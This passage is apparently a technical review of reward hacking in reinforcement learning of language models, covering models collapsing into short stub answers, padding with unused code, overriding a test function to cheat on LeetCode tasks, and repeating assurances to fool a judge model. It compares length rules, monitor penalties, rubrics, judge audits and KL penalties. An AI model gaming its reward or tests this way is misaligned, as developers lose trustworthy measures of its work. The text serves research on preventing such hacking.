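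This rule can discourage short guesses that the grader correctly rejects, but it doesn't help when the grader accepts a stub. The stub then counts as the shortest correct response, so neither it nor any longer wrong answer in the group is penalized. The rule also has no effect if the grader rejects the stub and no other response is correct, because there is no correct response whose length it can use for comparison.

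Gulhane and Indurthi tested the model with and without the length penalty, averaging over three training runs. The penalty stopped the decline in length, but the benchmark scores were mixed:

| Benchmark | Without length penalty | With length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88% | 44.52% |
| MATH-Vision | 25.92% | 24.08% |
| MathVista | 67.40% | 68.00% |
| MMMU | 48.00% | 47.11% |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08% | 31.56% |
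| Average | 43.06% | 43.05% |

The paper emphasises the gains in mathematics, and the average over the first three benchmarks rose by about half a point. But over all five, the gains and losses cancel out almost exactly. In this experiment, the penalty changed the length of the model's outputs but had no clear effect on its accuracy.

### Long responses without more reasoning

Alam and Rastogi (2025) looked more closely at what a model writes when a reward keeps its responses long, in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a puzzle that gives a table of 5 to 16 numbers and asks for the longest subsequence in which every number is larger than the one before. The model had to give the subsequence's length and the rows that form it. Each puzzle had exactly one solution, so a program could check both answers.

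When the reward depended only on whether the model gave the correct length of the subsequence, the model dropped its reasoning after a few updates and gave only brief answers. This length is a small whole number, which a model can often guess without finding the subsequence.

Alam and Rastogi then changed the reward to 0.9 for a correct length and 0.1 for using the requested format, including a reasoning section. GRPO can make the 0.1 bonus count as much as a penalty of −1. If seven wrong answers have the right format and the eighth completion is a stub without it, the stub again gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. With this reward, responses stayed about as long as before training.

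The longer responses didn't improve accuracy, and both versions ended up about equally accurate on the length and on the exact rows. Both gave the right length more often than the untrained model when the team took the most common answer from 256 samples, but they remained poor at finding the rows. With the format bonus, nearly all responses contained Python code, compared with 35.1% before training. The model didn't work through the code to get its answer, so the code was effectively filler. A filter for newlines or repeated sentences would have missed it.

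The comparison is imperfect because the run with the format bonus had a limit of 7,680 tokens and the other run had 2,048. But the higher limit should have given the model more room to reason, so it doesn't explain why accuracy failed to improve.

Alam and Rastogi also tried to predict the model's answers from simple features of the numbers, such as their range and the longest unbroken run of increases. These features explained almost none of the variation in the untrained model's answers, but 74% after training without the format bonus and 87% after training with it. They take this as evidence that both trained models relied on shortcuts. It isn't conclusive, and it is weaker evidence than the failure to find the rows, because some of the features approximate the right answer, so a model that solved the puzzle properly would also be fairly predictable.

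Rewarding the exact rows worked much better. The model's most common answer gave the right rows in 42% of the puzzles, up from about 8%. Guessing a small number no longer earned a reward, so the model had to get closer to solving the puzzle.

Rewarding an intermediate step was less successful. A second task asked for the largest set of activities that don't overlap, and a sensible first step is to sort the activities by end time. When Alam and Rastogi rewarded only correct sorting, the model submitted the sorted list as its final answer, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The model recovered if they switched to rewarding correct answers after 10 updates, but if they switched after 30, it no longer improved even on its training problems.

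In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), rewarding the content of the reasoning seems to have prevented short outputs without the need for a minimum length. With ordinary GRPO, responses shrank to almost nothing. When a rubric rewarded substantive reasoning steps, they grew without limit, and adding a length penalty kept their length stable. No run used the length penalty alone, but the rubric was enough to stop the shrinking without it.

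## What do the patches cost a run that never hacked its reward?

A length patch does very little harm to a healthy run that hardly ever produces completions below the threshold, but it can do a lot if many of the run's correct answers are that short. This conclusion rests mostly on arithmetic, because no published experiment seems to have tested prompt instructions, minimum-length masks and zero-reward rules on both hacking and healthy runs in one setup. The available measurements are indirect and come from patches against other kinds of hack or from penalties on answers that are too long.

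The closest to a direct test is Gulhane and Indurthi's penalty on short wrong answers, which barely changed the average benchmark score. But responses were already shrinking in the runs without the penalty, so those runs weren't entirely healthy. The penalty also didn't apply to correct answers, while most length patches affect them too.

### When a length rule leaves the best policy alone

Adding terms to a reward can change which policy (which way of choosing tokens) is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one family of additions never does this. Potential-based shaping assigns a number Φ, the potential, to every state, which for a language model is the prompt plus the text so far. Each new token then earns an extra

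γ × Φ(state after the token) − Φ(state before the token)

where γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Over a whole completion, these terms cancel in pairs. *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) works through the sum for language models. If every finished completion has a potential of 0, only −Φ(prompt) remains. This offset is the same for every completion of a prompt, so it doesn't change their ranking or the best policy.

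This kind of shaping would have no effect in an ordinary GRPO run, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels any amount added equally to all eight completions' rewards. It can only help an algorithm that assigns credit to each token separately.

A zero-reward rule doesn't have this form. It subtracts 1 from the reward for a short correct answer and nothing from the reward for a long one, so the offset differs between completions for the same prompt. Zhang, Yang and colleagues make the same point about penalties on long outputs, which change what the model is trained to maximise. Their argument is theoretical, and they did not test it with reinforcement learning. The theorem doesn't cover the other patches, since a generation floor changes which completions are possible and a loss mask changes which ones the model learns from.

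A rule that gives zero reward to completions shorter than L tokens leaves the best policy in place if that policy never writes fewer than L tokens and zero is never higher than the score it replaces. The rule then doesn't change that policy's reward and can't raise the reward of any other policy.

When the best answer is short, the effect of a minimum-length rule depends on the grader. Many graders only check whether the right answer appears somewhere in the text. With a 20-token minimum, "Oslo" then earns 0 but a sentence or two ending in "Oslo" earns 1, so the model only has to write some extra words. If the grader accepts only the bare label, no completion can satisfy both the grader and the rule, so every completion earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

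All this applies to the policy that training would reach if it ran long enough and never got stuck. Real runs stop well before that, so the rule's effect during training probably matters more.

### A short correct answer among eight

In a group of eight completions, a reliable grader might mark four correct and four wrong, with one of the correct answers shorter than the threshold. Without a patch, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1.

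A zero-reward rule changes the short answer's reward from 1 to 0. The mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation to about 0.484. The three long correct answers now get (1 − 0.375) / 0.484, about +1.29. The short correct answer gets −0.77, the same as a wrong answer. The other patches give different results:

| Patch | Long correct (3) | Short correct (1) | Wrong (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
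| Loss mask, short reward counts in the mean | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| Loss mask, short reward left out | +1.15 | 0 | −0.87 |
| Zero-reward rule | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Reward of −1 for short outputs | +1.13 | −1.89 | −0.38 |

A floor on generation length prevents short answers, and the longer answers earn a reward of 1 or 0 like any others. A prompt instruction makes short answers less likely but doesn't change how the reward is calculated.

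The damage in this group is limited. The long correct answers gain more than before, so training still favours correct answers overall, and the main effect is on length. The reward of −1 looks worst because it penalises the short correct answer five times as heavily as a wrong one.

Other groups are less forgiving. The next table shows the advantage of each short correct answer:

| Group | No patch | Short set to 0 | Short set to −1 |
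|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short correct, 7 long wrong | +2.65 | 0 | −2.65 |
| 4 short correct, 4 long wrong | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 1 short correct, 7 long correct | 0 | −2.65 | −2.65 |

In the group with a single success, a weak model may have solved the problem for the first time. The zero-reward rule discards that success, and a reward of −1 trains the model not to repeat it. The same arithmetic makes a negative reward effective against stubs.

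When all four correct answers are short, a reward of −1 trains the model to prefer the four wrong answers, because they then get +1. When all eight answers are correct, an unpatched run would learn nothing from the prompt, but a run with either rule learns to avoid a correct answer because of its length.

How much this matters depends on how often correct answers fall below the threshold. If the threshold is 20 tokens and worked solutions are several hundred tokens long, these groups should hardly ever occur. They would be common in a classification task where the model answers with a label, or with a threshold as high as the 60 words Mohsin and colleagues used.

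### Lost samples and longer answers

Besides changing individual advantages, a patch can reduce the number of groups that provide a useful training signal. Suppose a model solves a quarter of its attempts, half of its correct answers are short, and all of its wrong answers are long. Without a patch, about 90% of groups of eight contain both a right and a wrong answer. With a zero-reward rule, or a loss mask that leaves short answers out of the mean, only the long correct answers count as successes, and the share with a useful signal falls to about 66%. If the model solves only a tenth of its attempts, the share falls from 57% to 34%.

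The software generates and grades completions before ignoring them. Short ones take little computing time to generate, so little is wasted. Losing the successful ones matters more, especially on hard problems where the model has few other successes.

Han and colleagues' condition implies that a zero-reward rule can also lengthen answers in a run that never produced a stub, because the rule moves short correct answers from the rewarded completions to the unrewarded ones.

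The extra length is a drawback even if accuracy stays the same. A minimum length of 60 tokens on a task with 5-token answers makes the model write twelve times as much text, and the forced continuation may contain a second answer that contradicts the first. A reward for length can do more harm. Sinha and colleagues found that theirs led some models to pad their output with newlines.

If the developer removes an instruction from the prompt, the new prompt can be mismatched with the ones the model was trained on. The instruction also makes short answers rarer from the start, so training has fewer chances to reward the correct ones.

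### Patches against a different hack

The best measurements of a patch's drawbacks come from experiments on programming problems. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of ways to stop reward hacking, trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, and the model could cheat by defining its own version, which replaced the real one. Without any intervention, the trained model cheated on about 79% of the test problems.

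The benchmark included a control that most studies lack, a model trained on the same problems with the loophole closed. This shows how well a healthy run would have done. The interventions were:

- a penalty, which lowers the reward of completions that a monitor flags as hacks
- screening, which leaves flagged completions out of the update
- inoculation prompting, which requests the hack during training only

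The penalty resembles a negative reward for short outputs, and screening resembles a loss mask, with a monitor in place of the token count.

When the monitor was always right, runs with either the penalty or screening performed at least as well as the control. A patch that affects only hacks therefore seems not to reduce performance. Making the monitor less accurate lowered performance, presumably because it also flagged legitimate solutions. At the same accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more performance than the penalty, probably because, as the table above shows, a loss mask ignores a wrongly flagged good answer, while a penalty trains the model not to repeat it.

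Screening also gave less protection than the penalty. Hacking rose above 20% in four screening runs but only one penalty run. In one of those screening runs, the monitor came to discard more than half of the completions, so the hacks it missed had more weight in the much smaller batch that remained. A loss mask would also shrink the batch in a healthy run with many short answers, but the remaining completions would contain no hacks.

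Inoculation prompting had unpredictable effects. The prompt that protected best also reduced performance the most, which is consistent with the concern that effective instructions change more than the behaviour they target.

The benchmark used three random seeds per condition. A conference version, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a medical conversation task. It still reports fairly encouraging results, with the best interventions performing about as well as the control without a significant increase in hacking.

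A much larger follow-up, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), is less encouraging. It used ten seeds per condition and three tasks, and concludes that no intervention fully prevented hacking without some effect on performance. On the programming task, a model trained with a penalty based on a judge model's verdict scored 12.7%, only slightly above its level before training and far below the control. A more capable judge raised the score to 19.4%. With a penalty from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, the model scored slightly below its starting level.

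A very strong penalty, set at twice the reward for a correct answer and increasing with the monitor's score, caused 40% of runs to collapse into giving only wrong answers. In the medical task, better-designed interventions reduced performance little or not at all. A stronger judge with a lower threshold and easier training problems reduced hacking to the control's level with no loss of performance, and the equivalent setup with a probe lowered performance by 1.2 points.

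The loophole was open in every patched run, so a low score may come from the patch itself or from hacking that the patch failed to stop. These figures therefore don't directly show how much a patch would lower the score of a run that never hacked its reward. Separating the two effects would require applying the same monitor to the control, and Wong and colleagues don't list such a run among their baselines.

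False alarms matter here too. A length threshold is a very simple monitor, and its false alarms are the short correct answers. Wong and colleagues usually set their monitors to flag about 5% of honest completions. A 20-token threshold would flag a far smaller share of honest completions when the model writes long worked solutions, but nearly all of them when it answers yes or no.

### Penalties on long answers

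More studies have measured the harm from rules against long answers, because reasoning models are expensive to run. In many of these studies the unpenalised run was healthy, or at least still improving, so comparing it with the penalised run comes closer to showing how a patch affects a run that never hacked its reward. The limitation is that these rules discourage long answers rather than short ones.

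Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles. They first tried a length reward from Moonshot's Kimi models, which works out for each completion

λ = 0.5 − (its length − shortest in the group) / (longest − shortest)

This reward adds λ to the score of every correct answer, but to a wrong answer only when λ is negative. Moonshot had added it only after the main training and warned that using it earlier could do harm. When Yuan's team used it from the start, outputs quickly collapsed to very short text, the model explored fewer lines of reasoning, and accuracy became unstable.

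This is probably because the formula gives shorter completions 0 and longer ones less than 0 when all eight are wrong. Early in training, many groups contain no correct answer, so the reward favors giving up quickly. A rule meant only to save tokens can therefore make a healthy run start producing stubs.

The team's own method, Short-RL, applies the length reward under three conditions. The answer has to be correct. It has to be more than a set number of tokens (200 for the logic puzzles) longer than the shortest correct one in its group. And accuracy on the current batch has to be within 5 percentage points of the best so far. The results on the logic puzzles were:

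| Length reward | Puzzles solved | Tokens per answer after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 2,632 |
| Kimi's, added after normal training | 82% | 763 |
| Efficient, a discount for longer correct answers | 68% | 843 |
| ThinkPrune, a limit on length | 76% | 793 |
| Short-RL | 93% | 535 |

On the logic puzzles, a length rule changed the result by between −11 and +14 points, depending on its design. In each of three mathematics setups, Short-RL stayed within two points of normal training, while Efficient lost 5 to 12 points. The large improvement on logic may therefore be specific to those puzzles.

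When Yuan and colleagues relaxed the accuracy condition so that the length reward was active more often, answers became shorter but accuracy could fall. Removing the 200-token allowance also reduced accuracy, though allowances of 100, 200 and 300 tokens gave similar results.

In a second example, *Learning to Learn from Context* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer questions about long documents and tested it on CL-bench, a set of 1,899 such tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the score from 22.8% to 24.6%, but it also lengthened the model's median reasoning from 7,626 tokens to 10,481. Adding a length penalty that started at 8,000 tokens and reduced the reward to 0 by 16,000 lowered the score to 20.91%, below the 22.8% the model scored before reinforcement learning.

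The drop of 3.7 points corresponds to about 70 tasks, which is probably more than chance in the scoring would explain, though the comparison seems to rest on one run of each kind. Median reasoning fell to 4,012 tokens, half the length at which the penalty began, so a threshold evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will settle near it. The unpenalised run wasn't perfectly healthy, since it failed slightly more often on criteria about made-up content.

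Zhang, Yang and colleagues report results on AIME 2025, a US mathematics contest with 30 problems, for ART, a Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning and a length penalty. ART scored 51.25% with about 5,600 tokens per answer, while the model it started from scored 60.00% with 6,595. The team did not train a version without the penalty, so some of the loss could come from other parts of the training. However, when they shortened the original model's answers to the same length during generation, without retraining, it scored 54.17%, so much of the loss seems to be associated with shorter answers.

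### Accuracy and the length of reasoning

Despite these losses, shorter outputs are sometimes more accurate. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three models without a length penalty and with several kinds of penalty at different strengths. In many comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point and then levelled off or declined. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, which scored 24.7% at about 6,600 tokens with a penalty and 19.5% at more than 12,000 tokens without one.

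That gap amounts to between one and two problems out of 30, and the 24.7% is somewhat inflated because it was the best result from several penalty settings. With Qwen3-1.7B, the run without a penalty matched or slightly beat the best penalised run. Still, the pattern also appeared on programming tasks, and with three different penalties on the smallest model.

Nohara and colleagues' explanation is that longer reasoning has two effects. When they sampled many answers to each problem, the most common answer was correct more often as outputs got longer, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. But the individual answers also scattered more widely around it. Past a certain length, this scatter lowered average accuracy more than the improvement in the most common answer raised it. Someone who takes a majority vote over many samples may therefore prefer longer outputs than someone who uses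 a single answer.

In a healthy run, then, a patch that lengthens outputs can lower accuracy as well as use more compute. But a threshold of 20 tokens is far below the lengths at which accuracy declined, so the finding is more relevant to rewards that keep increasing with length. It also concerns real reasoning, so it doesn't show how filler tokens affect accuracy.

### What carries over to short answers

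The losses from a length penalty don't predict how large the losses from a minimum length will be. A penalty that begins at 8,000 tokens affects a large share of completions when the median length is close to that, and it removes text that the model was using to reason. A low minimum length affects few completions in a healthy reasoning run, and it lengthens them. If it does harm, it will mostly harm tasks with short answers, by causing padding rather than missing steps.

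Both kinds of rule give different rewards to equally correct answers, and GRPO's normalisation can turn a small difference in reward into a large update.

The lesson about timing probably applies here too. Early in training, successes are rare, so a rule that discards or punishes some of them has a larger effect than it would later. But this is also when a stub has the largest advantage, so a developer who delays the patch to protect exploration leaves the run exposed to stubs when the risk is greatest.

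Short-RL's most useful condition is that it never penalises a wrong answer for being long, which makes it safe for a healthy run. This condition is hard to copy for short answers. The equivalent would be to exempt every answer that the grader accepts from the penalty, as Gulhane and Indurthi do, but in a hacking run that would also exempt the stub, because the grader accepts it. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge the underlying limitation that their method needs a grader that can reliably tell whether an answer is correct.

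### Runs that did better with a penalty

Some experiments found that length rules and similar penalties help. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to reason about images with five special tokens, each of which stands for an operation such as drawing a line. The reward paid for correct answers, proper format and use of the special tokens, with deductions for overlong answers and for too many special tokens. The team removed one component at a time and measured accuracy on BLINK, a test of visual perception:

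| Reward | Accuracy on BLINK |
|---|---|
| All components | 51.3% |
| Without the format reward | 50.0% |
| Without the length penalty | 49.2% |
| Without the penalty on too many special tokens | 47.0% |

Without the length penalty, outputs were 43.8% longer and accuracy was 2.1 points lower. This is good evidence that a length rule needn't reduce accuracy, and it fits Nohara's results.

The largest drop is less relevant to healthy runs. Without the last penalty, the model wrote up to 18.7 special tokens per answer, compared with an average of 4.8 in the team's usual outputs, which Guo and colleagues describe as severe reward hacking. The run needed the penalty because another part of the reward had created this problem, so the comparison shows how much the penalty helps against a hack but doesn't measure any harm to a run that never had one.

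*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) also describes a length penalty that improved a run whose reward was already flawed. Without the penalty, the model's final answers grew quickly while its reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because the reward favoured long answers. With the penalty, reasoning and answers grew together.

A fairer test of a healthy run is *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post by Luc Feron and a co-author. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 2,400 mathematics problems with the reward

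R = accuracy × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here accuracy is 1 or 0, z is the answer's length relative to the other correct answers in its group, σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the penalty's strength. With α at 0.4, a correct answer always earns at least 0.6 and a wrong one earns 0, so the model can't gain by giving up. Accuracy on AIME 2025 was about the same as in a run without the penalty, and the pair saw no sign of collapse, even though their most compressed model used only about 15% of the original number of tokens.

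The accuracy check used only one attempt at each of 30 problems. A score near 65% then has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, so a moderate drop in accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed.

This run's good result is odd because Efficient, the worst performer in Yuan's comparison, uses the same kind of reward with a much smaller α. The starting model may explain some of the difference. Qwen3-4B could already solve many of these problems, whereas Qwen2.5-7B was still learning to solve logic puzzles when the penalty took effect. The normalisation may also matter. Feron and his co-author didn't divide by the standard deviation, so a small α meant a weak penalty. If Yuan's runs kept the usual division, a group of all-correct answers would have produced a strong push towards brevity however small α was.

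The penalty did have effects outside mathematics. In one test, the model had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word. The original model checked the text word by word and was right 94% of the time. The penalised model was right 84% of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors. When prompted to think step by step, it went back to checking word by word.

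In a second task, the model had to move a method out of a class and return the complete code. The most heavily penalised version often made the change and then stopped, leaving out the unchanged methods that followed. Reordering the code so that a later method also needed editing fully restored its performance. A rule against short answers might instead teach the model to pad its answers on tasks it wasn't trained on, and an accuracy score on the training task wouldn't reveal this.

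## What works on the cause instead of the length?

Stubs spread because they earn as much reward as real attempts, so the most direct remedy is a reward that stubs can't earn. Graders that check whether an answer does what the prompt asks have kept outputs from shrinking without a minimum length, and they can still give full reward to a correct one-word answer. However, they take far more compute than counting tokens, and most rely on a second model that makes mistakes.

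Developers can also check the judge for flaws before training, supply known answers for a few prompts, add a KL penalty, or reward brevity only in correct answers. The KL penalty is the least reliable of these because it discourages rare successes as much as rare hacks.

### Grading the content of the answer

The clearest comparison is in *LIFT*. A team at AI21 Labs trained Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of prompts with different graders. IFTrain consists of user requests with added rules about wording and format. A program scored each answer 1 if it met all the rules and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not it addressed the request. The team's own set, LIFT-Train, asks for a document on a given topic. Many of its rules concern content, such as a requirement to explain how a tournament began, and a judge model checked those.

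With IFTrain, the reward reached its maximum while the median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, then to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of answers had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. With LIFT-Train, the median stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no answer under 30 words scored that high.

The prompts may explain part of this difference, since LIFT-Train's prompts call for whole documents, usually with an outline. The team also trained on a version without outlines, whose prompts look more like IFTrain's but whose reward still covers content. Length stayed healthy there too. The topics still differed, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reward, but it suggests that the content rules made the difference.

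Models learned format rules more slowly with the richer reward. On IFBench, which tests such rules, IFTrain raised the score by 16 points and LIFT-Train by less than one. On two broader tests that resemble neither training set, IFTrain lowered the scores by 1.8 and 0.8 points, while LIFT-Train raised them by 0.9 and 0.3. These changes on the broader tests are small and may be partly noise.

The judge also accepted many invalid answers. In a test on 305 answers labelled by human annotators, it accepted 221 of the 227 valid ones and 45 of the 78 invalid ones when given only the relevant section. Given the whole prompt and document, it accepted 68 of the 78 invalid ones. These invalid answers came from models attempting the task, so neither figure shows how often the judge would accept a stub.

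In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, where a rubric stopped responses from shrinking, the reward takes more work to compute:

1. Before training, Gemini 3.1 Pro listens to each audio clip and writes a set of criteria for the question.
2. During training, it compares the model's eight completions and proposes new criteria.
3. It marks every completion on every criterion.
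4. The software drops any criterion on which all eight completions got the same mark, because it can't affect their advantages.
5. Gemini weights the remaining criteria, and the software adds the weighted score to the reward for a correct answer.

The team added these parts one at a time and measured accuracy on three audio benchmarks:

| Reward | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer and format | 75.2% | 62.2% | 63.1% |
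| The same plus fixed criteria | 76.2% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| The same plus new criteria during training | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| The same plus a length penalty | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |

Most of the benefit on MMSU came from the fixed criteria, which take less compute because the judge doesn't have to write new ones at every step. The quality of the judge mattered more. When the team replaced Gemini with GPT-audio-1.5, a weaker model, accuracy fell below ordinary GRPO's. Giving the rubric too much weight also lowered average accuracy.

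A rubric that rewards detailed reasoning can favour a long answer over an equally correct short one, just as a minimum length can. This is why the team needed the length penalty. *LIFT* has less of this problem because its prompts ask for the content that the grader checks.

Some tasks, such as counselling or fiction, are hard to describe in a rubric. For these tasks, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, kept an ordinary reward model and added penalties as hacks appeared. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 completions with their scores and could describe one pattern that the reward model seemed to score too highly. A smaller model then checked every completion for the patterns found so far, and each match lowered the completion's score by 0.5 points.

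Without penalties, the score on a counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and averaged 3.39 late in training. With penalties, the late average was 3.84. On a creative-writing benchmark, the late average was 56.0 without penalties and 60.8 with them. The penalties are still closer to a patch than a repair, because the reward model keeps its flaws and a pattern has to appear before a penalty can target it. For example, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew just as it did without penalties until a penalty specifically covered that opening. These results don't cover very short outputs, but a penalty of this kind could target a stock opening without also penalising a short answer such as "Oslo".

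### Checking the judge before training

Developers can also repair or replace a judge before the run, as Zhao's team did after their model learned to write stock openings. To do this, they need to know which of the judge's flaws matter. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predict this with a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

Here N is the number of completions per training step, p is how often the starting model writes a certain pattern, and FPR (the false-positive rate) is how often the judge accepts it. The result is the expected number of rewarded hacks per step at the start of training.

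With 256 completions per step, a pattern that the model writes 1% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 1.5. A pattern that the model writes 4% of the time and the judge accepts 30% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. The model should therefore exploit the second pattern first, even though the judge is half as likely to accept it.

To measure FPR, the team submitted an example of each of 14 known patterns as the answer to 471 maths problems. To measure p, they sampled 16 answers from the model for each of 250 problems. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for 300 steps with the judge as its only reward.

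The model wrote the patterns by itself only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the team first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the model came to exploit at least one pattern. The table shows how often each measure correctly identified the first pattern exploited. It also gives the AUROC on 24 of the runs, which is the chance that a measure ranks an exploited pattern above an unexploited one (0.5 is guessing).

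| Measure | First exploited pattern named | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Frequency in the model's output alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| The judge's overall accuracy | – | 0.379 |

The judge's overall accuracy was a misleading guide to whether it would fail. Of two related judges, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) failed in all three runs on hard problems, while the other failed in one. A third judge, which accepted each of the patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, never failed.

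In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns at a time, in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions, and the prediction based on exposure was correct every time.

In another four runs, the team tested something close to a patch by repeating earlier runs but rejecting one pattern by rule. Before training, they recorded predictions of which pattern would be exploited first, and they were right in three of the four. In two of these runs, the rule blocked the pattern that had taken off first in the earlier run, and another pattern took off only 10 and 20 steps later than the original had. Blocking one pattern therefore delays exploitation only briefly if the judge accepts others that the model also writes.

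All the hacks in the main runs occurred on hard problems. In the first ten steps, an accepted answer had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. This agrees with the arithmetic for a single stub among failed attempts and suggests starting with easier problems would lower the risk of hacks.

No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs, but that doesn't make 1.92 a safe limit. The patterns that did take off had first received between 234 and 804 rewards, so one that receives a single reward per step may need more than 300 steps. Exposure also predicts only the first hack, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often took over later.

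The audits took little compute, about 12 hours on a small GPU compared with about 175 GPU hours for the main experiment. An audit can't harm a healthy run, because it doesn't change the training. But it covers only the patterns on its list, and a sample of 4,000 answers will often miss a pattern that appears once in ten thousand. The evidence comes from one small model with planted hacks, so it isn't clear how well the method would predict hacks that a larger model invents.

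### Known answers for a few prompts

Having correct answers for a few prompts may be enough to keep a judge reliable on the rest. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on grade-school maths without known answers. After each completion, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used its log probability of answering "yes" as the reward.

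At first, this raised accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as rewards based on the true answers did. When the pair trained for much longer, however, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The completions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or adding empty assurances that it must be correct. Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

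They then showed the judge the correct answer for a small share of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable when that share was 10% and declined only slightly when it was 1%.

To explain why 1% is enough when the other 99% still reward the hack, Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The logarithmic form of the reward may also help. Once a hack works, the judge might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 for one completion and 0.999 for another, a difference of only 0.009 in the logarithm. If the judge has the answer, it might give "yes" a probability of 0.0001 for a wrong completion and nearly 1 for a correct one, a difference of about 9.

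Rentschler and Roberts didn't divide by the standard deviation, so a prompt with a known answer could count about a thousand times as much as one without. Standard GRPO would remove this difference in scale, and 1% might then be too little. This explanation is untested.

The method requires a small set of reliable labels and a judge's verdict on every completion. The anchored runs also don't show whether it would stop a collapse into short text, since their hacked completions weren't short. But a judge that has the right answer should at least detect when a completion contains no answer, provided it isn't as easily fooled as the judge in Zhao's run, which also had reference answers.

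Another option is to start with a reward that is easy to obtain and switch to a reliable one later. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on programming problems with four rewards based on its own confidence. Each reward averaged a measure of certainty over the tokens of a completion, so the model could raise its reward by writing shorter, more confident completions.

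With the four confidence rewards, completions shrank from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100. With real test cases as the reward, they still averaged about 5,300. One confidence reward briefly reached 16.6% on a coding benchmark, compared with 15.4% for real tests at step 100, but scores for all four then levelled off or declined, and one of them had fallen to 9.3% by step 200.

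The team then took models from various points in these runs and trained them with real tests for another 40 steps. For one of the rewards, a model from step 50 reached 15.1%, about the same as a model trained with real tests from the start. A model from step 105 reached only 12.0%. Two of the other rewards did less lasting damage, and their models from step 105 recovered to 14.2% and 14.8%.

A reliable reward can therefore sometimes rescue a run that has begun to collapse, but it is safer to switch to one early. These models were still writing hundreds of tokens, so the better reward had more to reinforce than if they had been writing only empty strings.

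### A KL penalty

A KL penalty leaves the flawed reward in place but makes a takeover by stubs costly. How much this helps depends on the coefficient β that multiplies the penalty. Suppose stubs earn 1, everything else earns 0, and the reference model writes stubs with probability q. In the policy with the best balance of reward and penalty, the odds of a stub are

q / (1 − q) × e^(1/β)

If the reference model writes a stub once in a thousand completions, this gives:

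| KL coefficient β | Stubs in the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.2 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% |

A small penalty coefficient may slow the takeover by stubs but hardly helps in the end. A large one can keep stubs rare, but it limits every other output that earns a reward of 1 by the same formula. If the model initially solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts, a coefficient of 0.2 limits its eventual success rate to 13%. In practice, the penalty restrains both stubs and correct solutions less than these figures suggest, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives rare rewards more weight.

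The experiments are broadly consistent with this. Jin and colleagues' settings included a coefficient of 0.005, and they still describe the collapse as inevitable. The settings they name as changing its speed are the number of samples per prompt and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. In ironbar's runs, a stronger penalty only delayed the collapse. The sycophancy models that stayed stable at a coefficient of 0.2 also had a length floor and supervised training.

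Unlike a length rule, a KL penalty doesn't treat a short answer like "Oslo" as a failure, because the reference model already gives short answers to short questions. In a healthy run, the penalty slows learning and may lower the final score if the model has to move far from its starting point. Computing the reference model's probabilities for every completion also takes extra time and usually extra memory.

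### Rewarding brevity only in correct answers

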